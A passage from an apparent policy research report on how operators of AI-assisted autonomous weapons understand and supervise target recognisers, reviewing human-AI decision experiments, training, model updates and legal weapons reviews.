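People who saw the two-variable formula were much better at predicting the model's output. In the first experiment, they were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw an opaque eight-variable model, but this difference did not appear in the second. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

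When a model overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see how the model worked corrected the price less than people who could not. The model's formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, however little a buyer would want them, so people who could see the formula had all the information they needed to notice the problem.

The researchers suggest that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. People who had just worked out the model's high price were probably also influenced by it when they gave their own. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and seeing its workings no longer made them worse at correcting it.

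The researchers designed the strange apartment after noticing that the formula valued bathrooms too highly. The same explanation that hindered users when they were making decisions thus helped people who had time to look for mistakes. This supports Wood's view that explanations are mainly for those who design and repair a system, and suggests that legal reviewers and testers might also benefit from explanations.

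Bansal and colleagues studied the kind of explanations that classifiers usually provide. Their 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from law school admission tests. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, because most earlier studies had used an AI so accurate that people would have done best to accept its answers. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

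Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with a recommendation and a confidence score. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see.

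The researchers also tested an adaptive design that explained the second most likely answer as well as the first when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. When the design used explanations written by a human expert, 70% of those judging beer reviews found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. For the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. An army that chose an interface by these ratings would have chosen the explanations, even though they did not significantly improve decisions.

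The results on the logic questions are probably the best guide to systems in which a language model explains a recommendation in fluent prose. The researchers wrote short arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and style as those for the right ones. Seeing an explanation of the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. A language model can write a good paragraph on why a lorry is a self-propelled gun, so good writing isn't evidence that the identification is correct. An explanation would help more if it pointed to something the operator could see, such as "no gun barrel in the last three frames", and the operator had time to look.

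### Making people think first

If people agree too easily with an AI's suggestion, a designer can delay showing it to them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this. One group had to give an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. Another waited 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image. A third saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared all three with displays that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

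The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI missed that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. This table shows how often participants identified that ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

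When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people whom the design made think first. The design helped, but people without any AI still did much better on these pictures.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Given that three quarters of the suggestions were right, the averages imply that people made to think first did slightly worse on those correct suggestions, at about 67% against 72% for the others. That is a bad trade-off for choosing meals but might be a good one for a weapon, because the extra mistakes would mostly let lawful targets escape.

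Participants tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they were least likely to resist bad advice. Those who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more on some measures. An army could order operators to use an interface they disliked. But if the interface hid its suggestion until they entered an answer, the army could not easily stop them from entering an arbitrary one just to see the suggestion.

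### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

An interface can also warn operators when an input is unlike the system's training data. Engineers can build a second model that measures how far an input lies from the training examples and triggers a warning above some threshold. Puscas describes a similar idea in which the system signals "I do not know" to the operator or requests help.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a warning in their fourth experiment, with 800 people. When an apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, some participants saw a red message saying that the combination was unusual and that they should take it into account. They corrected the model's price estimate more than those who did not see the message. The harm from showing the formula also essentially disappeared.

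This is one of the most encouraging results on interfaces, but the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual and showed the message only for those. The message also described the problem, and most people know enough about homes to see why a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment.

A real detector will miss some unfamiliar inputs and raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. Only 9 of its roughly 59 warnings, or 15%, would be justified. Operators would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more unfamiliar objects.

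Some warnings can avoid this problem by describing the conditions instead of the object. A light meter can reliably detect dusk. If testers have measured the recogniser at dusk, the screen could show "Low light: in tests, 12% of lorries labelled as guns". The operator then knows which mistake to expect, and the warning is true before any lorry appears. This works only if somebody has run the tests, and it doesn't protect against conditions that nobody thought of.

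Warnings may also change who is blamed. Puscas points out that if an AI were perfectly transparent, responsibility for errors might fall entirely on the operator. A warning that appeared for two seconds during a busy attack could later look like proof that the operator should have known better. A record of how long the warning was visible and what else was on the screen would make that judgement fairer.

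### Why the better of the two often does better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an operator does when deciding whether to stop a strike. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. They may still help in some settings, since results varied greatly between experiments and few experiments resembled supervising a weapon.

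It mattered much more who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
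| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the translation experiment, in which people with better French learned more about where the system failed. It also implies that an army may gain more from better video, or from operators who can recognise vehicles in bad video, than from a cleverer explanation.

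Average accuracy is slightly misleading for weapons, though, because a supervisor who can only call off strikes cannot add a wrong one. On the invented snowfield, the drone flagged 284 objects, 77 of them armoured vehicles. If an operator judges each flagged object correctly 90% of the time, about 69 correct strikes and 21 wrong ones remain. The share of strikes that are correct rises from 27% to 77%, but about eight vehicles are missed.

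That assumes the label doesn't influence how the operator judges the object. If the operator instead accepts half of the flags without really looking, about 73 correct and 114 wrong strikes go ahead, so only 39% are correct. Much of a human supervisor's value therefore depends on whether the interface encourages people to look at the target or at the label.

### What changes when there are only seconds

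Puscas warns that explanations can add to an operator's workload in intense combat. Chen and colleagues suggested that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this idea or whether time pressure weakens the benefits of transparency. The 2024 experiment found faster decisions, but its participants were not hurried, so it doesn't settle the question. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review, does mention some evidence that transparent displays helped people start evasive manoeuvres sooner when drones met a hazard.

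The imaginary munition roughly illustrates the difficulty, because its operator has eight seconds to look and decide during a dive. Someone who reads four words a second would need five seconds to read a twenty-word explanation, leaving three to look at the target. The 30-second wait that helped people think about their meals is longer than the whole dive.

Designers could move much of the work to the quieter part of the flight:

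| Design | During the eight seconds | Earlier in the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Action, reasons and expected outcome | Action and outcome only | All three, while the munition searches |
| Confidence score | Quick to read, but easy to obey without looking | Compare scores with known objects in the area |
| Explanation of an output | Little time to read it | Use it to investigate a doubtful label |
| Thinking first | Too slow, unless the operator has already judged the object | Operator labels vehicles before seeing the machine's labels |
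| Warning | Useful if short and rare | Warn when light or ground leaves the tested range |

Asking the operator to label vehicles beforehand seems feasible on a road with one lorry every three minutes. By the time the munition dives, the operator may already have decided that the object is a lorry, and only has to notice that the system's label differs. On a busy street there would be too many vehicles to label beforehand, and the operator would again have only eight seconds to identify the object.

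The quiet period is also a problem, because people are bad at watching a screen on which nothing happens. Puscas describes Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to be alert when it fails. Having the operator label vehicles may also help here, because it gives them something to do. But an expert Puscas interviewed said that after a long lull it is hard to make sense of a sudden event "no matter how good the interface is".

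### What the user must know before the screen lights up

Even a very good display comes too late for some decisions, because the commander chooses the area, the targets and the length of the flight before the munition sends back any pictures. In the farmland scenario, a warning about dusk would appear fifteen minutes after launch. The operator could then call off the search, but a commander who already knew that the recogniser works less well at dusk would have planned a shorter flight. If the enemy jams the link, nobody will see the warning.

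A display's warnings also cover only the conditions that testers examined, and its confidence scores are only as good as the data behind them. If nobody has tested the recogniser on lorries with ladders on the roof, the display may label a ladder as a gun barrel with high confidence and no warning. Operators who know how narrow the tests were have reason to doubt the display even when it shows no warning.

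Operators need some knowledge to make use of what an interface shows them. Without it, a brief "low light" message will mean little to them. Puscas therefore treats a good mental model, built before use, as a fundamental requirement for working with an autonomous weapon, and says that interface design cannot make up for poor training.

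## Can training give operators an accurate picture of a learned system, and keep it accurate?

Training can teach operators where a system fails if someone has already found the failures and they follow a pattern. In experiments, training has mostly helped people only with the kind of failure they practised on, and researchers tested them right after the lesson. An update can also shift the system's errors to situations where operators have learned to trust it.

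### Being warned and seeing it fail

The simplest training is to warn operators that the system makes mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning with experience of actual failures. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

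The experimenters taught all the students to find faults by themselves, and told them that the software could fail and that they should check it. During practice, the software caught all ten faults for half of the students but missed two for the other half, and the experimenters made sure that those students knew about the misses.

In the test, the software handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had seen the software miss faults during practice. The study was small, so these figures probably represent eight of ten students and two of eleven, but the difference is still large.

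The difference between the two groups had almost disappeared by the next missed fault (22% against 18%). The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulator, but the first real failure of a weapon may kill someone.

The last fault came with a false diagnosis. The practice made no difference, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Those who had seen missed alarms watched the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but checked the diagnoses no more carefully than the others. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the software gave false diagnoses during practice. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms.

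People became suspicious of the function they had seen fail and went on trusting the system's other functions. That is reasonable, but it means a training course has to include every kind of failure that matters. Operators who have practised with a system that mislabels lorries as guns may still believe the display when it wrongly shows no people near the target.

About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair did so even though they had checked every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. A review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That seems right if "prevent" means eliminate, but a reduction from eight in ten to two in eleven would still be useful to an army. The review also found that people become complacent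 when several tasks compete for their attention, so giving an operator fewer tasks at once may help as much as better training.

### Choosing what to teach

A more ambitious course would teach the error boundary itself. An instructor can't show an operator every image the system gets wrong, so the difficulty is which ones to pick. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, started from an assumption about how people learn. Faced with a new case, people recall a similar one and do what worked there, and if they remember nothing similar, they fall back on habit. The method then runs as follows:

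1. Take many cases with known answers, and work out for each whether the person or the AI is likelier to get it right.
2. Draw a circle around each possible example that takes in similar cases, and keep it small enough that most of them call for the same choice.
3. Estimate how many mistakes people would avoid if they applied the example's lesson to everything in its circle.
4. Pick the example that avoids the most, then repeat, counting only the mistakes that remain.

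In the lesson, the person tries the example, then sees the right answer and the AI's answer. The person next sees two more cases, which mark out the circle and call for opposite choices, and finally writes down a rule for when to use the AI.

The researchers tried this on online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to an AI. The AI was simulated to be always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so its error boundary was about as simple as possible. Even so, only 25 of the 50 people who took the lessons wrote down the right rules. Those 50 people scored an average of 58.2 out of 100, against 57.6 for people who had no lessons. The comparison slightly favored the untaught group, who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

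People who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. The lessons may have caused this difference, or the people who understood them may have been more careful workers anyway. Mozannar and colleagues also noticed that people with the right rules often failed to follow them.

Since half of the workers could not put the lesson into words, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write the rules. They first recorded how well people did alone and when they chose to use the AI. The software then searched for groups of similar cases in which a change of habit would help most. It measured the gain from teaching a rule as

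mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make by following the rule

The most useful training is not necessarily about the system's worst failures. Suppose operators make 24 mistakes when they accept a recogniser's labels for 200 vehicles at dusk, but would make only 14 by judging for themselves. Training them to rely on their own judgement at dusk would prevent 10 mistakes. The recogniser may be far worse in fog, but if operators already ignore it there, training them to do so would prevent none.

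A language model then described each group in a sentence, and the software looked for counterexamples to it. One group contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description didn't say that the highways were empty, so one counterexample was a busy street at night. After two revisions, the description mentioned an "uncongested highway".

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of a language model. Some people also saw live recommendations on when to use the AI.

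| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised people's accuracy with traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct picture in 20. This was the only statistically significant improvement over people who used the AI without lessons. Everyone, including the untaught group, had already seen a card listing the AI's accuracy in various conditions, such as 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 90% for those with more than five, so the lessons helped beyond what a good manual would provide. Adding live recommendations to the lessons didn't help, and it slowed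 people down.

The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suspect there was little left to teach because the model was so much better than the people and its explanations so often expressed uncertainty. Stringham and colleagues, who later repeated this experiment with a different measure, also tested whether software could find failure patterns they already knew about. Mozannar and colleagues' method did not recover the patterns accurately, though asking a language model to describe the failures came close in some cases. People may therefore have learned their rules well and still been misled, because the rules were inaccurate.

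Stringham and colleagues also propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. The hypothetical snowfield drone made 50 errors in testing, 23 of them on its 100 snow images, so the pattern "snow" has a coverage of 46% (23/50) and an error ratio of about 0.30 (23/77).

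coverage = 23/50 = 46%
error ratio = 23/77 ≈ 0.30

In their tests, they treated a pattern as worth teaching only if the system was wrong at least one time in three (a ratio of 0.5 or more). The snow pattern would fall below that threshold. They recognise that a field like medicine may need a lower one, and a weapon surely does.

With the threshold at 0.5, five patterns accounted for 38% of the errors that an older language model, GPT-3.5, made on a set of school mathematics problems. The stronger GPT-4o had only one such pattern, which accounted for 11% of its errors. Users of GPT-4o would have had less to memorise, but the pattern would not have warned them about the other 89%. If this also holds for recognisers, operators of good ones will need some way to deal with errors that fit no pattern.

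### Does it help to know about AI in general?

Armies also run courses on AI in general, which are cheaper because one course serves every system. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, provide some evidence on the effects of general knowledge about AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, with the advice right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

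The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, using quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience of programming and using AI. People with the least background changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that a little knowledge made people overconfident.

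If they are right, a short course could do harm by moving soldiers from the bottom of the scale to the middle, where people are most inclined to follow the machine. That risk is a good reason to test soldiers after such a course, but the survey is weak evidence against holding one. Nobody in it took a course, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. Changing an answer to follow the advice was also not necessarily a mistake, because about half of the advice was right.

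Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who misidentified every aircraft in practice later changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The translation experiment with French speech had a similar result. An afternoon spent learning to tell lorries from self-propelled guns in poor video might therefore protect an operator against relying too much on the AI as well as a lesson of the same length on neural networks would.

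Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where everyone learns something about AI and working with machines. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. After adjustment for several differences between the groups, the cadets adopted the AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time and the others about 18%. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. This difference in description had little effect on the comparison group.

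Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and most of the earlier work they cite on soldiers and AI concerned attitudes. The result is encouraging, but the study didn't test a course. The academy selects its cadets, who took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group and after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against the comparison group's 52%. Neither practice scores nor AI background significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from the public. If West Point's training made the difference, it probably didn't do so by raising the kind of knowledge the quiz and questionnaire measured.

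Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did, in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the count seems to include people who already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the cadets' total of 516 is close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

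### What operators forget

None of these experiments retested participants a month later, so they don't show how long the effects of training last. People generally lose skills they don't use, and operators of a reliable system get little practice at noticing its errors.

Suppose a recogniser mislabels one vehicle in 200 and an operator sees ten vehicles a week. On average, the operator will meet a mistake every 20 weeks. The chance of meeting none in half a year is

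(199/200)²⁶⁰ ≈ 27%

Operators also get more used to accepting labels each time one is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore need more refresher training after a recogniser is improved, although a commander might well expect them to need less.

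Refreshers could consist of staged failures in a simulator. In the spacecraft experiment, one fault missed by the software was enough to make most of the warned students watch for the next, so short sessions might be enough. But the software missed a fifth of the faults during practice. Soldiers who trained at that rate might distrust a system that is nearly always right, unless instructors also told them how rare failures are in service. Refreshers also depend on the same people staying in the job, and Patriot soldiers often moved on before they were proficient.

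### How a better version can make the team worse

Even if operators remember their training perfectly, an update to the system can make what they learned wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Nobody tells the doctor, so she keeps relying on it for them.

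An invented example with a weapon shows how large the effect can be. A recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles, of which 600 are in the open, 200 under trees and 200 at dusk. Its operators, judging from video alone, are right 90% of the time in each condition. They have learned that the recogniser does badly at dusk, so they use their own judgement then and accept its labels otherwise. An update then raises the recogniser's accuracy from 90% to 93%.

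| Vehicles identified correctly | In the open (600) | Under trees (200) | At dusk (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 588 | 192 | 120 | 900 |
| Old version, trained operators | 588 | 192 | 180 | 960 |
| New version alone | 594 | 146 | 190 | 930 |
| New version, operators with old habits | 594 | 146 | 180 | 920 |
| New version, retrained operators | 594 | 180 | 190 | 964 |

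The update fixes the recogniser's problem at dusk but creates a new one under trees, where the operators trust its labels. Without new training, their mistakes double from 40 to 80, an increase of 4 percentage points, and they do worse than the recogniser would alone. If they are retrained to use their own judgement under trees and accept its labels at dusk, their error rate is 0.4 percentage points lower than before the update.

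A general warning that the system has changed would not help these operators much. If they responded by ignoring the new version completely, they would get 900 vehicles right, fewer than with their outdated habits.

Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their factory game. Halfway through 150 objects, they raised the accuracy of the game's AI, Marvin, from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, they scored lower than people whose Marvin had never changed.

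The game's payoffs, a gain of 4 cents for accepting a right answer and a loss of 16 for a wrong one, help to explain this. A worker who knew exactly when the old version failed earned 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object on average, and equally good knowledge of the new version would have raised this only to 3.4. In the worst case, where every new error fell on objects that the worker still trusted, the average would drop to

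0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

The researchers' update did not have to be that bad. Workers also recovered after a while because they got immediate feedback, which weapon operators often lack.

Bansal and colleagues measure how disruptive an update is with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

They calculated it for programs that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. In each comparison, they trained an early version on 200 examples and a later one on 5,000. The later versions performed better overall but made mistakes on 24% to 60% of the cases the early versions had got right. Most real updates add proportionally less data, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption.

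A high overall score can also be misleading, because the score may be much lower in some conditions. In the invented example, the new version misidentifies at least 46 of the 900 vehicles that the old version identified correctly, so the overall score could be as high as 854/900, or 95%. But the score under trees could be no higher than 146/192, or 76%. An army would have to calculate the score separately for each condition in which operators rely on the recogniser.

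Developers can also train the new version to avoid new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses the value of λ. In tests, raising it at first made the new version more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond some point the loss grew. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to each user. With the best variant for each user, the improvement ranged from about 4% for some to 60% for another. In an army, this would give different operators different versions of the same weapon, which might be worse than the original problem.

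### Retraining the recogniser at the front

An army may have good reason to update a recogniser often. A model trained in summer gets worse when the leaves fall, or when the enemy repaints its vehicles or builds decoys, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on new data. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes occasional updates, regular updates and a continuous cycle in which new data keeps flowing back into the model. He writes mainly about medicine, and uses the term "update opacity" for the resulting problem that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed the system.

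Even engineers may not know how retraining has changed a system until they have tested the new version. Hatherley notes that extra training data sometimes lowers accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

Copies of a system can also start to behave differently when they are updated on different data. In Hatherley's example, two hospitals update the same diagnostic program on data from their own patients, and a doctor who works at both gets different diagnoses for identical symptoms. The same problem would arise if two brigades trained their target recognisers on their own footage. An operator who transferred from one brigade to the other would still be certified to use the weapon but would be wrong about when it fails.

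Frequent updates may leave operators no time to learn from experience. One worker in the factory game needed about 45 objects to work out when Marvin failed. An operator who found out what three vehicles a day really were would need 15 days to see as many. If the army replaced the model every two weeks, the operator would not have time to learn when each version failed, even if the recogniser's errors were as easy to learn as Marvin's.

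Operators therefore need to learn about an update before they use the updated system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and other research in which merely announcing an update helped to repair trust after failures. A useful announcement would describe the change by conditions the operator can see, for example "better at dusk, now wrong about one vehicle in four under trees". To write such an announcement, testers must score every new version separately in each condition before its release, which takes time and fresh images with known answers.

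A short practice session could follow. Mozannar and colleagues' method of choosing lessons looks well suited to this because it starts from people's present habits and searches for cases where those habits cause mistakes. After the hypothetical update, it should choose lessons about vehicles under trees first. An army could find out fairly cheaply whether half an hour of such practice is enough by testing operators on recorded video before and after.

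Sometimes the army can't wait for the lesson before installing an update. In the invented example, operators with outdated habits get 92% of vehicles right with the new version. If the enemy's new camouflage has cut their results with the old version from 96% to 91%, the commander should install the update at once and train the operators as soon as possible. If they still get 94% right with the old version, it is better to hold the update back until they have had the lesson and any new legal review the change requires is complete.

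## How could a legal review test whether operators understand a weapon?

An army could test operators in a simulator before a weapon enters service, when the state should be carrying out a legal review anyway. Otherwise, it may not discover that its training has failed until an operator misjudges the weapon in combat. Legal reviewers currently concentrate on the weapon. Military testers do study operators, but it is unclear how much of their findings reaches the lawyers.

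### What lawyers and testers examine now

Article 36 does not prescribe a review method. Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, describes the traditional method in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers decide whether the item counts as a weapon, look for specific bans or restrictions, and apply the general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons. A state may then add its own policies. Reviewers judge the weapon's normal or expected use and leave its actual use to commanders.

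Under this approach, the reviewer pays little attention to the operator. Sanders and Copeland (2020) point out in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the reviewer normally presumes the operator will comply with the law. That presumption is reasonable for a rifle, because a soldier who knows the law can follow it by choosing whom to shoot. But someone who knows the law perfectly could still launch the invented snowfield drone without knowing that most of its flags there are wrong.

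In 2023 the CCW expert group agreed that reviews should consider, among other things, a weapon's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of target. The list, quoted in another post in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, does not mention operators, displays or training. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, but its passage on legal reviews concerns the reviewer's need to understand the weapon, not the operator's.

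Existing law may still allow a review to consider the operator. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), a component is part of the weapon system if it is integral to the weapon, and the Netherlands and Switzerland count a missile's targeting sensor on this basis. By the same reasoning, a supervisor's display should count when the weapon relies on the supervisor to call off bad strikes. Training is harder to describe as part of a weapon, but reviewers can hardly describe a weapon's expected use without assuming that its operators have had certain training, and they could ask for evidence of it.

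SIPRI (2025) notes that Article 36 clearly covers autonomous weapons, but that it is less clear how far it covers software that only supports human decisions. A state might therefore review a munition but not the planning software that advises the commander where to send it.

Testers pay more attention to people, at least in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for early tests in which "actual operators" carry out whole missions in a controlled setting. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds calibrated trust and human–machine teaming to the subjects of early testing. For later tests under operational conditions, its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers usability, interfaces, and cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning because their test methods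 are not mature.

These tests can show that a display is easy to use, but not that its operator knows when the recogniser fails. They are still worth running. Singh (2025), in a presentation on finding improvised bombs with AI, reports that changing only how the human fitted into the system significantly changed the results, even though the system's technical performance stayed the same. One of the arrangements used a simple rule in which trust grew with each correct AI decision and fell after an encounter with a bomb. Real operators may not follow such a simple rule, which is a reason to test them as well.

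### A prediction test

The most direct way to find out whether people can foresee what a weapon will do is to ask them. A test could work like this:

1. Testers collect scenarios that neither the developers nor the instructors have seen, and establish what the weapon ought to do in each.
2. Ordinary crews take the course and read the manual that the army really intends to use.
3. Before each simulated engagement, the crew sees what it would know before launch, such as the map, the time, the weather and the intelligence. It says whether the weapon will act correctly and, if not, what mistake it expects.
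4. The weapon's actual software runs the engagement while the operator watches the real display and can intervene.
5. Testers score the predictions separately for each condition. They keep the results from the crew until the end, so that the test does not turn into a lesson.

The crew has to predict before the screen shows a label, because a commander decides whether to launch without seeing one. Anyone who sees the word "gun" next to an obvious lorry can tell that the recogniser is wrong, even if they know nothing about the recogniser. Supervisors do need to catch such mistakes, so testers should also record the interventions in step 4.

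Asking which mistake the crew expects guards against lucky guesses. Buchan warns that when nobody can explain why an AI system passes its tests, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement", and a crew's correct predictions could also be luck. Giving the scenarios to soldiers who know the vehicles but have not taken the course would also help. If they predict as well as the crews, the course has taught the crews nothing useful about the weapon.

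Much of this already exists in some form:

| Element | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Real operators carry out whole missions | In American test rules |
| Scenarios vary the terrain, weather and tactics | In Copeland's proposed "functional review", which Australia has added to its review guide for a trial |
| Developers do not see the final test cases | In American test rules, for testing the AI model |
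| People predict what the system will do | In laboratory experiments; a proposal for weapons |
| Reviewers attach conditions to their approval | Established practice |
| Reviewers base those conditions on crews' predictions | A proposal |

No state appears to have published a review procedure that tests whether operators understand a weapon. This is weak evidence that no state uses such a test, because states usually keep their reviews secret. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews.

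### Two crews and a hundred trials

Scoring the test is harder than it looks. In a hypothetical example, a weapon fails in 20 of 100 simulated engagements. Crew A predicts 18 of the failures but also raises 4 false alarms. Crew B predicts success every time.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures foreseen | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| False alarms | 4 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Correct predictions | 94 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
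| Engagements the crew would allow | 78 | 100 |
| Failures among those | 2 (2.6%) | 20 (20%) |

Crew B's score of 80% equals the weapon's own success rate, so the crew has shown no understanding of when the weapon fails.

Raw accuracy becomes more misleading as the weapon improves. Suppose a later version fails only 2% of the time and both crews keep their habits, so that crew A still foresees 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other engagements. Their scores are then

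crew A: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 95% = 94.9%
crew B: 0.02 × 0% + 0.98 × 100% = 98%

Crew B now gets the better score, as it would with any weapon that fails less than about 5% of the time. An army that used this score to promote operators would reward those who never doubt the weapon.

A reviewer should ask what share of the failures the crew foresaw and how often it raised a false alarm. Neither figure is enough alone. For example, a crew that always predicted failure would foresee every failure but never use the weapon. The reviewer also needs the failure rate among the engagements the crew would have allowed, because those are the strikes that would happen in practice.

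The review should report all these figures separately for each condition and type of mistake. If the two failures that crew A missed were the only two under trees, the crew may know nothing about how the weapon behaves there. It also matters whether the weapon ignored a real gun or attacked a lorry in those two cases.

### How many trials are enough?

Crew A foresaw 18 of 20 failures, or 90%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the crew's true rate could be much lower than 90%.

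A perfect score has limits too. If a crew makes no misjudgement in 300 independent trials, its true rate of misjudgement could still be about 1%, because a crew with that rate would get through all 300 without a mistake about one time in 20:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

As a rule of thumb, if a test produces no mistakes, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 or higher, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

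The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. A crew that has never heard of the problem at dusk will probably misjudge dusk scenarios repeatedly, so a hundred similar scenarios reveal little more than a few would. Similarly, 300 trials with one crew don't show much about crews who had a different instructor.

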